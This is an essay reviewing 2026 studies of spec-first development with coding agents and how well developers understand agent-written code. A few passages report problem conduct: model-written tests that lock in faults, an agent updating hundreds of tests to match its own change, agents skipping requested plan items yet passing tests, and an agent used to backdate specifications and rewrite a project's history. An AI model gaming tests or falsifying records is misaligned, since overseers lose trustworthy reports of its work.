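In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) studied larger programs. They added small deliberate errors, called mutations, to 145 past changes to three open-source scientific projects, and kept only the errors that the projects' own tests missed. A model then wrote tests for the faulty code. Depending on the project, 2.4% to 4.8% of these tests revealed the fault, while 8% to 17% enforced it, passing on the faulty code and failing on the correct version. After several later changes to the projects, 83% to 91% of the enforcing tests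 still enforced the fault. Unlike an agent in spec-first work, the model had no specification to compare the code with, but Konstantinou and colleagues' results suggest that having one may not help much once the model has seen the code.

Design A has a fault of this kind. Suppose the card company takes two minutes to refuse the 12:01 retry. The payment fails at 12:03, so under the specification the next attempt should be at 12:08, but at noon the program had already saved 12:06 as the time for that attempt. If an agent writes a test for slow refusals by reading this code, the test will probably check for 12:06 and pass. If a developer later corrects the program, that test will fail. Unless they know how the retry times work, they may trust the test and undo the correction.

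Osmani raises a related case in which an agent changes what a program does and then updates hundreds of tests to match. All the tests pass again, but that doesn't show whether every update was justified.

### How much more a specification could say

A better specification can settle such choices, but only if its author has thought of them. Adding the sentence "A change to the delays applies from each payment's next failure" would distinguish Design A from Design B. Agents also tend to follow such sentences. Zhu and colleagues tested two agents in a project filled with code that did the opposite of what the researchers wanted. The agents followed a written rule and produced working code in 59 of 60 trials, compared with 38 when they had only a code example and none when they had no guidance.

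Osmani doubts that people writing a specification can think of enough of the details it needs to settle. Turning a specification into code takes an enormous number of small decisions about data, errors, speed and unusual cases, and two engineers who work from the same document will build systems that behave differently in many ways. A specification detailed enough to settle everything would be "more or less the program", written in a language that no computer can run. He adds that there is often no correct specification to write in advance, because people find out what they need by building and using the software. In *A Blast from the Past*, Tornhill estimates that each stated requirement brings tens of unstated design requirements.

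In *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026), published on the blog Haskell for all, Gabriella Gonzalez examined a real specification. OpenAI had published Symphony, a program that hands out work to coding agents, with a document that was supposed to let any agent rebuild it. The document lists database fields, gives a formula for the delay between retries and includes passages of code. Even so, when Gonzalez asked Claude Code to build Symphony in the language Haskell, the resulting program was faulty. After she had it fix several bugs, the program still made no progress on a sample task, creating an empty project. That was one attempt in a less common language with the models of early 2026, so it is weak evidence of how well agents would do now. Her description of the document is stronger evidence, because anyone who understood all of it would already know a good deal about how Symphony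 works.

*A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code*, another post from Computer Things, gives a good reply to the claim that a complete specification is just code. It treats a specification as a set of possible programs and code as one member of that set. People writing a specification can stop adding detail once they would be happy with any reasonable program in the set. Someone who wants a tool to convert miles to kilometres may not care whether the answer appears in a text box or a pop-up. *TestJack* (2026), a study of coding benchmarks, similarly notes that people routinely leave out requirements they expect any reader to infer, which does no harm as long as writer and reader share a background.

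The other reply is a demonstration in *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, where Monperrus (2026) gave Claude Code a 926-word specification for a simple coding agent and got a working program without editing anything by hand. That program then built another working version of itself from the same specification. Monperrus recommends keeping specifications under 1,500 words and leaving out data structures and libraries. He thinks reviewers should check the specification instead of the generated code, which he regards as a build product that a team can regenerate at any time, like a compiler's output. He acknowledges that his example is simple and that nobody knows how well the method works for much longer specifications.

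These replies show that a team can get an acceptable program without a complete specification. Osmani and Gonzalez are too pessimistic on that point, and even the Symphony document is only a sixth as long as the code it describes. But if many programs would satisfy a specification, an approver can't learn from it which one the agent wrote. To provide that knowledge, the specification has to describe the design, and the more of the design it covers, the closer it comes to the program in length and difficulty.

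Extra detail can also make a specification less useful for understanding the software. Tornhill worked at two companies that drew diagrams of their software before writing it. At the first, developers sketched the main parts and talked colleagues through them, and the sketches later helped newcomers find their way around. Then tool vendors extended the diagrams so that a computer could generate the whole program from them, and the diagrams became too bloated for people to understand. Many approvers already read only parts of their specifications, and they will probably skip more if the specifications get longer. Implementation details also add to spec decay.

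Golatkar and colleagues, most of whom work at Amazon, propose something in between. Their "skeleton" declares a program's main parts, the data each part holds and what each function must do, and leaves the rest to the agent. A skeleton for the payment program might specify one next retry time and a count of failures for each failed payment, which rules out Design A without any tests. When agents rebuilt 13 Python libraries, they passed 29% of the tests with only a description of the task and 74.2% with the best descriptions of structure. On the benchmarks where the researchers compared written specifications, those that described only behaviour improved results by at most 9.4 percentage points. Too much detail, even correct detail, made results worse, especially for smaller models.

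The researchers derived those skeletons from finished, working programs. A developer starting a new project has no such program to work from, and has to come up with the structure or approve one that the agent suggests. Reading a skeleton should tell an approver more about the design than reading a list of behaviours, but the experiments tested only the programs, not whether anyone understood them.

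The author of a specification still has to decide which choices to specify. Asking a model to list everything a requirement leaves open is easy, but the lists are long. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) reports an experiment in which each requirement contained one planted ambiguity. A model's review found it 30 times out of 30, but the typical review listed seven points, and only 17.3% of all the points concerned the planted ambiguity. *CONTRA* (2026) describes a more selective method, now a plugin for Claude Code. It generates programs under the different possible answers to a question and asks the developer only if those programs behave differently. If the tool tried changing the delays at 12:03, it would find that Design A and Design B behave differently and could ask which one the shop wants. It would not ask about a second copy of the card-charging code, because the program would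 behave the same with or without it.

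## Experiments on how well people understand code an AI wrote for them

An approver can't tell from a specification which of many possible programs the agent wrote, but they may learn about the program by, for example, prompting the agent, looking through its changes and trying out the result. Three experiments published in 2026 measured how much people knew after working on code with an AI. In all three, people who had more AI help knew less on average, although the gap depended on what the researchers asked.

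### Finding errors in code

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, gave 35 students, academics and professional developers three small Java tasks. One program removed the last line break from a piece of text, another turned percentages into grades, and the third calculated invoices for different types of customer. Each participant wrote one program by hand, made another with a chat assistant, and only read the description of the remaining task. In this crossover design, each person took part in every condition and so served as their own comparison. Different people did different tasks by hand, so an easy task could not favour one condition.

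The researchers told participants that the study was about code quality and efficiency, because people who expected a test of their understanding might have studied the code more closely than usual. Each participant produced two programs, which both had to pass the researchers' tests. The researchers then put four mutations into each program, and five into a finished program for the task the participant had only read about. A mutation was a small change, such as turning a plus into a minus or changing a number by one. Participants had to find the mutations without any other tools.

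| | Written by hand | Made with the chat assistant | Never seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutations found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Estimated time per mutation found | 32.5 seconds | 41.6 seconds | 87.2 seconds |
| Average length of the search | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Correct code marked as wrong, as a share of all marks | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

The times per mutation are estimates from a statistical model that adjusts for the task, task order and each person's experience. The unadjusted averages are higher, at 37.1, 60.4 and 108.5 seconds, partly because of a few very slow searches. By the paper's estimates, participants took about 2.7 times as long per mutation in unseen code as in their own, or 168% longer. One sentence in the paper reverses this comparison, stating that they took 268% longer in their own code.

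Code made with the chat assistant was therefore much closer to hand-written code than to unseen code. The researchers conclude that people gain at least a partial understanding of the code by writing prompts, judging the answers and fitting them into a program. The difference between hand-written and chat-made code is also less certain. Participants were an estimated 22% faster per mutation in code they had written themselves, with a plausible range of 1% to 38%.

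The results for unseen code may be more relevant to spec-first work. Participants had read a description of what the program should do but hadn't seen its code before searching it for errors, and they missed a third of them. Someone who approves a specification without opening the code is in roughly the same position. However, an approver spends far longer on a specification than anyone would spend on a short task description, and may also have tried out the program.

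Participants took 24 minutes 41 seconds on average to write a program by hand and 14 minutes 31 seconds with the chat assistant. They took about half a minute longer to search the code made with the assistant for mutations, and missed more of them, but writing and searching together still took about 17 minutes, compared with 27 for the handwritten code. However, each program was a single short method, and three participants said they expected the difference in understanding to grow with the size of the task.

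Participants saved time but didn't spend it on checking the code. The researchers reviewed the screen recordings and found no obvious difference in how people tested the two programs. Ten people said in interviews that they had checked the generated code only superficially, and one of them called it "a problem for my future self".

### Answering questions about an agent's code

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a website for "zic-zac-zoe", a variant of noughts and crosses. Half the students used Aider, an open-source coding agent that edited their files directly and let them accept or reject the changes. The other half used a chat assistant that could not see their code. The researchers had instructed the assistant to give only short examples of syntax and to refuse to write the project, so these students wrote most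 of the code themselves. The experiment therefore compares delegating a program with mostly writing it, rather than one ordinary AI tool with another.

The students had up to 50 minutes and didn't know that questions would follow. Another model then used each student's code to write 12 questions about their program. When answering, the students could not look back at the code, except for any pieces included in the questions.

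| Question | With the agent | With the restricted chat assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70.1% | 79.3% |
| Which of these two equivalent pieces of code is yours? | 59.3% | 96.0% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63.0% | 86.0% |
| What would happen if this piece of code changed? | 74.1% | 75.0% |

Agent users had two options when asked to recognise their own code, and did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. Many of them had presumably never read it closely. The gap of 23 percentage points on the question about purpose is more worrying. Students were shown the code and asked only what it did, so forgetting the code can't fully explain the gap.

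There was almost no gap when students had to predict the effect of a change. One question was about the line on the page that shows whose turn it is. The program finds that line by a label, and students had to say what would happen if the label changed on the page but not in the rest of the code. The line would never update. Predicting the effects of changes is a major use of a mental model, so this result is evidence that agent users understood at least something about their code. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with an agent still learn how their website behaves. The experiment was also too small to rule out a real difference of ten points in either direction.

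The students then had 20 minutes to extend their programs. They had to add a way to win by taking all four corners, give the symbols colours and add a reset button. Everyone now used the restricted chat assistant, so nobody could delegate the work. Those who had started with the agent scored about 4 percentage points higher on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Balepur and colleagues think this small difference hides two larger effects that nearly cancel out. Using a model, they estimate that agent users' more complete starting programs raised their scores on the extension task by about 18 points, while their weaker comprehension lowered them by about 20. They also estimate that without the better starting code, agent users would have scored about 14 points below the other group. These estimates are weaker evidence than the comparison of the two groups, because the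 researchers could assign the tools at random but not comprehension. Students who understood their code better may also have differed in other ways, although the researchers adjusted for scores on an earlier web programming quiz.

That quiz also predicted comprehension in both groups, but it predicted the quality of the first program only among students who had written most of it themselves. Among students who used the agent, the weaker ones handed in programs as good as those of the stronger ones but understood them less well, so a team leader could not tell them apart by looking only at the finished programs.

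### Learning an unfamiliar library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied whether people learn the ideas behind the code they produce. They recruited 52 developers who had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. More than half had been coding for at least seven years. The developers had 35 minutes to write a timer that printed each second while other parts of the program ran, then a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. All could search the web, and half also had a chat assistant that could see their code and write a complete solution on request.

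The developers knew that a quiz would follow, but the researchers encouraged them to work as fast as they could. According to Anthropic, where the researchers did the work, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group averaged 67%. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. Either gap is substantial, at about three-quarters of a standard deviation. The gap was largest on questions about debugging and smallest on questions about reading code. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

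Shen and Tamkin think that people who worked without AI learned more because they made more mistakes. The typical developer ran into three errors without the assistant and one with it. Some of these errors were mistyped names, but others came from misunderstanding Trio. For example, a programmer who leaves out the word "await" before calling certain functions gets a warning and has to find out why, and the quiz covered that idea. Five of the participants in the mutation experiment likewise said that their own mistakes showed them where to look for errors. A coding agent fixes its own mistakes, so its user gets little of this practice. But none of the experiments deliberately varied the number of errors, so this explanation remains untested.

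Other research shows that AI doesn't always reduce learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares several randomised experiments, including one by Contractor and Reyes. Among their 211 participants, access to an assistant raised later scores on tests without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The people who gained most had used the assistant to explain concepts. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants, AI help led to worse results once people had to work without it, mainly among those who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

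The Trio quiz also tested knowledge of a library, not of a particular program. A developer could know Trio very well without knowing how an agent had used it in the clinic's reminder program. Knowing the library would help them work that out, so the experiment is better evidence of how well approvers could repair a program later than of what they know about it when they approve it.

### Remembering code and understanding it

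The three experiments used quite different measures, and a person could do well on one and badly on another.

| What people had to do | What it mostly captures |
|---|---|
| Pick out names or code from their own program | Memory of the code |
| Say what a piece of code is for | Ability to explain the code |
| Predict the effect of a change | Ability to simulate the program mentally |
| Find mutations | Memory, reasoning or both |
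| Extend the program | Understanding, general skill and the quality of the existing code |
| Take a quiz on a library | Knowledge that applies to other programs too |

A developer may get full marks in a mutation test by remembering the original code, without thinking about what it does. For example, the test might change the clinic's program so that its hourly sweep looks for appointments 24 to 24½ hours away instead of 24 to 25. The developer who wrote the original line may notice the change because they remember a 25. A developer who has never seen the code can get the same marks by reasoning that an hourly sweep with a half-hour window will miss some appointments.

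Oertel and colleagues asked participants, for each mutation they had marked, whether they had remembered the original code or had to think. On average, participants said they had remembered the original code for 59.3% of the mutations they found in hand-written code and 34.3% of those they found in chat-made code. By that count, they found roughly half of all the mutations in hand-written code from memory, and just over a quarter of those in chat-made code. Memory alone could therefore account for the whole advantage of hand-written code. This doesn't show that participants understood both programs equally well, because someone who remembers a line doesn't need to reason about it.

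The researchers acknowledge that they may have measured recall instead of comprehension, but argue that the result is still valid because both contribute to cognitive debt. That argument is reasonable for a developer who has to repair a program the same afternoon, but less convincing for one who returns to it after six months and may have forgotten the lines while still knowing why the clinic uses a sweep. All three experiments tested people in the same session in which they produced the code, so they can't show how long either advantage lasts.

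The results on the code's purpose and on the extension task are probably the most relevant to approvers. Few approvers will ever need to pick their own code out of a pair, but they may well have to say what part of a program does before deciding whether to change it. The extension task is closest to real maintenance, and the agent group did no worse on it. Its members started with better code, as approvers usually would.

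### How people worked with the AI

Averages for people who used AI hide large differences between individuals. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the developers who had the assistant and sorted most of these developers into six groups.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
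| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

Half of the developers who had an AI assistant scored about as well as those without one, or better. Those who had it fix their code scored lowest and took longest, even though they were busy throughout. Retyping the assistant's code instead of pasting it made no notable difference to scores, so effort helps only if it involves thinking about the code.

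The groups are tiny, and people chose for themselves how to work, so the two who scored 86% may have been more curious or better programmers to begin with. Anthropic says the analysis doesn't show that these habits caused the scores. The results also don't show that an approver can understand a program as well as its author by asking a few questions at the end.

In the zic-zac-zoe results, the six students who asked the agent to explain the code at some point had an average comprehension score of 63.5%, the lowest for any style of prompting. They may have asked because they were already lost. Students who turned the requirements into technical instructions, such as which part of the page should show the status, averaged 74.3%. The most common approach was copying the requirements into the prompt. Balepur and colleagues found that 25 of the 27 agent users did this, in 79% of their prompts,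 and those students averaged 65.4%. Many students used more than one approach, so the groups overlap.

Students' scores were also related to how they reviewed the agent's changes. Sending a new prompt automatically accepted the last change, and students who at some point did this without reviewing the change averaged 61.5%. Those who accepted all the changes at once averaged 66.4%. Those who accepted them file by file averaged 77.7%, still below the average of students who had written most of their own code. The file-by-file group had also scored higher on the quiz beforehand, at 71% compared with 60% for those who skipped reviews. Careful review may help people understand code, or people who already understand code may be more willing to review it.

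Oertel and colleagues also examined copying in the mutation experiment. They measured how much of each participant's prompts came word for word from the task description, and how much of the final program came from the assistant. People who copied more of the description took longer to find each mutation, and so did people who used more of the generated code. Those who did both were slower than the two separate effects would predict. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, and they use copying as a rough sign that a person wasn't engaging with the task.

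This finding is relevant to spec-first work because giving an agent a specification is much like pasting a task description into a prompt. An approver who has argued over every requirement is more engaged than someone who copies a paragraph, but is still thinking about what the program should do. The students who understood their code best had thought about how to build it.

### Judging one's own understanding

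There is some evidence that developers can tell how well they understand a program, which would help them decide when to read more of it. Oertel and colleagues asked participants to rate their understanding of each program from 1 to 5 before searching it for mutations. Participants took about 20% less time per mutation for each extra point in their rating. Their ratings of how well they understood the task description showed no such relationship. Most people gave high ratings for both, which makes any relationship hard to detect, but the result fits the view that someone can understand the requirements well and still be slow to find a fault.

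The same ratings suggest that many people didn't notice the difference between their two programs. Of the 33 participants with available ratings, 18 rated hand-written and chat-made code equally, 12 rated the hand-written code higher, and three rated the chat-made code higher. Twenty-seven of the 33 gave chat-made code a 4 or a 5, although participants missed a fifth of the mutations in that code.

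The students who built zic-zac-zoe judged their own understanding fairly well. Agent users reported understanding their code less well than the other group did, and students who gave higher ratings generally scored higher. Some wrote that they hadn't had to think, or hadn't looked at the changes because they could see that the game worked. One rarely reviewed the changes despite expecting this to be "detrimental in the long run". Even so, students preferred the agent to the restricted chat assistant for future work, and most liked the idea of being able to switch between the two. Some developers who had used AI in the Trio experiment also said afterwards that they had been lazy and wished they had paid more attention.

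These results are partial evidence against the worry that people mistake knowing what a program does for knowing how it works. People with a weaker understanding often knew it was weaker. But a correlation shows only that the ratings put people in roughly the right order, and it would be just as strong if everyone were overconfident by the same amount. People who know they understand too little may also decide it isn't worth fixing.

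### What newer models might change

The participants used models that were well behind the best ones by late 2026. The Trio experiment used GPT-4o, and the zic-zac-zoe experiment used GPT-4.1. The mutation experiment used Qwen3-32B, a small model that the researchers ran on their own machine with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. When they gave it only the description of the grade calculator, its first attempt failed all ten times. The same researchers used tools including Claude Opus 5.5 to work on the study's software.

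Recent agents can do much more. In *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 add features to a working bookmark manager, which meant changing its database, its interface and the code between them. The agents carried out 32 plans without human help, and every result passed the researchers' tests of the required behaviour.

Better models could widen the gap in understanding. Participants whose grade calculator failed had to look at the code or at least describe what was wrong, but those whose program worked first time could move on without reading it. Shen and Tamkin expect larger losses with agents for a related reason. Some of their participants spent several minutes composing a single question for the assistant, which may have helped them understand the task. But Oertel and colleagues note that a stronger model might write code closer to what a developer expects,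 and so easier to understand. Eight of their participants, mostly novices, blamed their poor understanding on code that was unfamiliar or needlessly complicated.

Two smaller experiments that Oertel and colleagues cite also found less of a difference. In one, with 15 people, an AI assistant improved participants' performance on an existing program but not their comprehension. The other, with 21 people, found no major difference in comprehension between people with and without AI, although those who let the AI steer them struggled when they had to work without it. The evidence for some loss of understanding is fairly good, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how large the loss is for current agents and large programs.

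### Experiments with approved plans

None of the three main experiments tested an approved specification. The researchers wrote the requirements, and no agent interviewed participants about them. Balepur and colleagues suggest that later studies test plan mode. Two other experiments come closer to testing an approved specification.

In *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia*, Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues (2026) asked 14 students and professional programmers to add two features to a system for managing academic conferences. One feature controlled who could see which details of a submitted paper, and the other suggested reviewers. Participants worked on one feature with Claude Code, which drafted a plan for them to review, and on the other with Aporia, an experimental tool that asks yes-or-no design questions and keeps a list of the answers. Both tools ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

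After 25 minutes on each feature, participants had to describe the rules their program followed, without access to the code or the running program. With Claude Code, 12.1% of the rules they described contradicted what the program did, compared with 4.7% with Aporia. One participant wrote that people unconnected with a paper could see nothing, but the program let them open the PDF. Participants also left out an average of 2.6 of the program's rules with Claude Code and 1.7 with Aporia, though that difference could be due to chance.

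Minutes after reviewing a plan and trying out the result, people were therefore wrong about roughly one rule in eight. The rules described what the program did, which a specification is supposed to explain. The comparison with Aporia suggests that answering many specific questions gives people a more accurate understanding of the program than reviewing a long plan. However, one participant admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some questions.

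Seven of the 14 participants began to doubt their design when they had to describe it after using Claude Code. One of them said, "I was not careful enough to approve the plan". The people who tried to explain zips and locks reacted similarly. Kasibatla and colleagues also asked participants to rate their confidence before and after the description, but they report only how closely the two ratings matched, so it isn't clear whether confidence fell on average.

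Felder and colleagues compared two ways of approving a plan for the bookmark manager. Sixteen developers who didn't know the program planned one feature in the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They planned another with Waypoint, which highlights the plan's assumptions and decisions and lets developers comment on each one. They spent an average of 18.0 minutes reviewing and revising with Waypoint and 8.2 minutes without it. Each developer then answered three questions from memory, two about how the existing program worked and one about how their own plan met a particular requirement.

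The 16 participants' scores on a three-question quiz did not differ significantly between the two methods, although 15 of them said that Waypoint gave them a better understanding of what the agent would do. A quiz this short, with so few people, could easily have missed a real improvement. Still, the result is a reason not to rely only on developers' own reports that a longer review helped them understand.

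Before building the tool, Felder and colleagues interviewed ten other practitioners. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they expected to check the code later or could easily undo it. One said repeated requests for confirmation had trained them to press Enter and "yes, yes, yes".

A developer who understands a plan perfectly may still be wrong about the code. The developers in this experiment never saw the finished features, but the researchers checked 51 specific requests that developers had added to their plans and found that the agents had not followed nine of them. In one case the agent built only the server part of the plan and left out the web and mobile changes, yet the result still passed the researchers' tests.

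Neither experiment included people who wrote the code themselves, and neither asked participants how the finished code worked. No published experiment appears to have tested whether people who approved a specification could explain how the resulting code worked. The closest evidence comes from courses and projects in which people worked from specifications. These include the student projects in *Is This Code Mine?* (2026), where agents often wrote both the specification and the code.

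## What people who worked from specifications know about their code

The most detailed study of people working spec-first is *Is This Code Mine?*, by Pinto, de Freitas and Ribeiro. They examined the projects of 18 pairs of students who specified and built whole applications with coding agents in a university course, and asked the students what they knew about the code.

### Eighteen applications in a week

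The course was an elective on AI-assisted software development at a university in Latin America. Most students were close to graduating, and 64% had worked in software development, mainly as interns. They used AI a lot, but only 21% had ever let an agent work on its own, and 39% had never written a specification before asking an agent for code.

Each pair of students had one week, from 29 September to 6 October 2026, to publish an application of their choice with at least 100,000 lines of code. They had to write a dated specification for each part before its code was written, and label every saved change with the agent that made it and the specification it implemented. These labels let the researchers compare the students' answers with the projects' histories. Thirty-three of the 36 students answered the survey.

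Agents added 69% of the 277 specifications to the projects, and students declared only three as handwritten. The other 30% had no declared origin, and at least some of those also came from agents. The researchers found 27 prompts that asked for a specification, one of which read only "you can write the spec". The specifications from agents were more complete than the undeclared ones (91% had acceptance criteria, compared with 73%), so a thorough specification didn't show that a student had thought hard about it.

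Students edited only 12% of these documents after implementation began. Much of the code was also not strictly spec-first. In 14% of cases, the specification was added in the same saved change as the code it described, and only 39% of the lines added to the projects came from changes that referred to an existing specification.

| What the researchers asked | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of the ideas that were the student's own | Median 50% |
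| Share of the final code that was the student's own | Median 20% |
| Share of the generated code the student had read | Median 30% |
| Is the code truly yours? | 27% agreed, 48% disagreed |
| Could you explain any part of it to a colleague? | 58% could not |
| Do you know where each feature is implemented? | 61% did not |
| Could you change it without the agent? | 55% could not |
| Do you feel responsible for its defects? | 52% did |

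The 58% is the share of students who disagreed with a statement about explaining any part of the code. A student who could explain only half of the program would probably disagree too, so the figure doesn't show that 58% could explain none of it. Even so, most students reported that they didn't know how the program works or where things are in it, and a specification doesn't supply either kind of knowledge. Of the 17 students who felt responsible for the program's defects, six could not have changed the code without the agent.

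Many students felt no more ownership of the specification than of the code. A third thought the specification was truly theirs, and 48% agreed that it described the system they had wanted.

### Which students knew their code

Pinto and colleagues combined each student's answers about the code into a knowledge score and compared it with other measures. The correlations below compare rankings, so 1 would mean that students fell in the same order on both measures, and 0 would mean no relationship.

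| Measure | Correlation with knowledge of the code |
|---|---|
| Confidence in one's own programming | 0.60 |
| Share of the code credited to oneself | 0.49 |
| Share of the generated code read | 0.35 |
| Hours spent on the assignment | 0.25 |
| Share of the ideas credited to oneself | 0.22 |
| Share of the team's code traceable to a specification | 0.07 |
| Share of the team's changes made by agents | −0.04 |
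| Share of the team's specifications written by agents | −0.14 |

Only the first three are statistically significant. Students who had read more of the code reported knowing it better, but the evidence for this link is weak. The researchers ran 36 such tests without correcting for their number, so they could expect about two significant results by chance. The correlation with reading only just passes the usual threshold and would not remain significant after a strict correction, though the correlation with programming confidence would. Each student also reported both their own reading and their own knowledge, and a confident student may report more of both.

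The study does not settle whether an approver would know the code better after writing the specification by hand. It found no relationship between who wrote the specifications and how well students knew their code, but students declared only three specifications as handwritten. The authorship measure mostly separates teams that declared an agent's work from teams that declared nothing, and both members of a pair received the same value.

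A comparison within pairs avoids some of these problems, since both students worked on the same program. In 10 of 14 pairs, the student who had made more of the saved changes felt more ownership of the code, but they did not report significantly more knowledge of it. With so few pairs, the comparison could have missed a real difference in knowledge. Still, the result fits the idea that directing an agent makes people feel a program is their own without teaching them much about it. One student took credit for 70% of the ideas and none of the code, and had not read any of the code. Agents had added every specification in that student's project.

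### What the deadline and the line target did

Only three pairs reached 100,000 lines, and all three got there with generated code that their application never used. In one project, the working application made up 742 of the 137,733 lines. In another, a student had an agent write backdated specifications and rewrite the project's history so that they would appear to have come before the code.

Most pairs didn't go that far, but they still had too little time to study their code. The median project had 11,115 lines, and the median student spent eight hours on the assignment. A student who spent all eight hours reading would have had to read about 1,400 lines an hour. One student said they hadn't reviewed the agent's code because of "the stress of the 100 thousand lines" and a lack of time. People in that situation would know little about their program whether or not they had approved a specification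 for it.

Many of the students also lacked the skills to judge the code. Before any question about this program, 55% said they could not debug an error without help, and only 36% thought they could tell whether generated code was correct. Some of those who could not change their application without the agent might have been just as unable to change a classmate's program.

The study had no comparison group, such as pairs who prompted an agent without specifications or had a month instead of a week. Students also rated their own knowledge, in a survey for their instructor. Pinto and colleagues plan to compare these ratings with individual oral examinations later in the course.

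### Understanding over a whole term

*Practical Implementation Report on Introducing Spec-Driven Development Using AI Agents* (Tanaka, Igaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a course at Osaka Institute of Technology in which 14 third-year students in four teams built web applications over about two months. In the course's workflow, an agent investigated each task, wrote a plan, carried it out and reviewed the result, while the students checked each document. Every week from the second week of the project, an instructor asked each student one-on-one to explain the code they had added, and scored their understanding from 0 (none) to 3 (full). Students separately rated how much AI had helped them that week.

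The team that used AI least for writing code scored consistently well. The other three teams' scores dropped in the fourth week of the project, when their use of AI for writing code became very high, and most teams' scores improved the week after. One team improved while using less AI, but another improved while using as much as before. By the sixth and seventh weeks most teams scored well, and across the whole course AI use and understanding were not significantly related.

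The team that recovered without cutting back on AI is good evidence that students can learn to understand code an agent wrote. The students had a strong reason to do so, since the instructors told them when their understanding was poor and would ask again a week later. Tanaka and colleagues think this may be why they found no relationship between AI use and understanding. However, the numbers are very small, and the understanding scores were the instructors' impressions. The scale students used to rate their AI use also mixed how much they used it with how helpful they found it, so a student who used an agent constantly and got poor results would not have had the highest rating.

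Students in a Swiss course were more confident in their code than their understanding of it justified. In *A Lean and Spec-Driven AI-Assisted Software Development Lifecycle for Applied AI Education*, Martin and Schwander (2026) had business students specify each feature, design it, and have an agent write tests before the code. Thirteen of the 34 students completed a survey afterwards, and nearly all of those 13 were beginners or had basic programming knowledge. All 13 agreed that the specification step had made them sharpen their requirements before the agent started building. Most were confident that the code was correct, although many had reservations. But of the positive statements in the survey, they agreed least with the one that said they could follow and check the agent's code at any time.

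These students may have been right to trust code that passed its tests, and their answers suggest they knew they couldn't follow all of it. That is still uncomfortable for someone approving a specification, because the students had clearer requirements but struggled to read the code. They checked the agent's work more often by trying out the program than by reading the code.

Surveys of this kind may understate the problem. Six of the 13 admitted on a rating scale to accepting suggestions without really understanding them, but 11 described doing so in their own words. They blamed tiredness in long sessions, time pressure and features that were beyond their programming skills. Researchers at the University of Victoria in Canada found something similar in a study of 43 software architecture students, *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues, 2026). Existing rating-scale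 questions failed to reveal how far some students had given up judging the AI's work. This emerged only from written answers and group discussions.

The Victoria students delivered design documents and then an implementation. The teaching team later added requirements, so students had to rework their programs, which tested their understanding more severely than a questionnaire would. By then, some were stuck in a codebase "they had created but could not understand", as the researchers put it, and relied on AI even more to get out. They described being ashamed of this and losing interest in the work. Others kept or regained their judgement, for example by editing the AI's plans before it wrote any code, having it work in small steps they could test, and asking it to explain the result. The discussions don't show how often either outcome occurred.

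### Professional developers

Students may not know enough yet, so evidence from experienced developers matters more for most approvers, but there is much less of it. The closest study is *Beyond the Prompt* by Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026), in which ten developers with an average of six and a half years' experience used GitHub Copilot on a program for tracking golf rounds. None had seen its 67,000 lines of code before. They spent up to two and a quarter hours working in order through a document that described how a new set of screens for creating tournaments should behave. They could run 136 tests but couldn't see how the tests worked.

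After each task, the developers explained how they had approached it and how their solution worked. Three models graded the explanations, checking descriptions of the solution against the submitted code. The score covered the first two tasks, and the ten developers averaged about 8.7 out of 14 points.

One developer's program passed 112 tests, but the developer scored zero for understanding. "No understanding; I didn't really look at any files," they said. Another scored 10 points with a program that passed only 31 tests. Among the other eight, those whose programs passed more tests also tended to explain their work better. Test results therefore gave some indication of who understood their program, but would have been badly misleading about the developer who scored zero.

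The four developers who did well on both measures averaged 10.8 points. They spent only 1.5% of their session viewing the code, or about two minutes of a full-length session, and about a quarter of it watching the agent work. They may have seen a lot of code while watching, because Qiao and colleagues counted watching the agent's edits separately from viewing code. This is some evidence that following an agent closely can partly replace reading its code afterwards.

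However, the scores measure more than knowledge of the code. Six of the 14 points were for describing the process, so a developer could score 10 with only half the points for the solution. The developers were also given finished requirements instead of answering an agent's questions and approving a draft. With ten participants, the study can show that an experienced developer can get good test results without knowing the code, but not how common this is.

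In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026) watched 14 developers in Bangladesh build a small management application with their own tools. Several kept the agent's plan in a file, and some made the agent wait for approval between phases, which is close to spec-first work. Midway through, the researchers asked each developer to explain, fix or change part of the application. Three who had written the critical code themselves went straight to the right file, while three others couldn't find the code.

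Two developers had typed hardly any of their code but were as fast as those who had written theirs. Their teams had given the agent shared instructions on how to structure programs, so it put everything where they expected. Another developer deliberately read the name of every function the agent had written. This suggests that approvers can often find their way around code they didn't write if it follows conventions they know. At the clinic, a developer whose team always keeps scheduling code in one place could go directly to the reminder sweep. Familiar conventions would help less with questions such as what clears the "done" mark when a patient moves an appointment.

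Latif and colleagues conclude that developers' understanding depended on these habits and not on seniority. That conclusion is a little too strong for their data, since all three developers who couldn't find the code were juniors. But one of the three who found it fastest was an intern, so inexperience alone doesn't explain the results.

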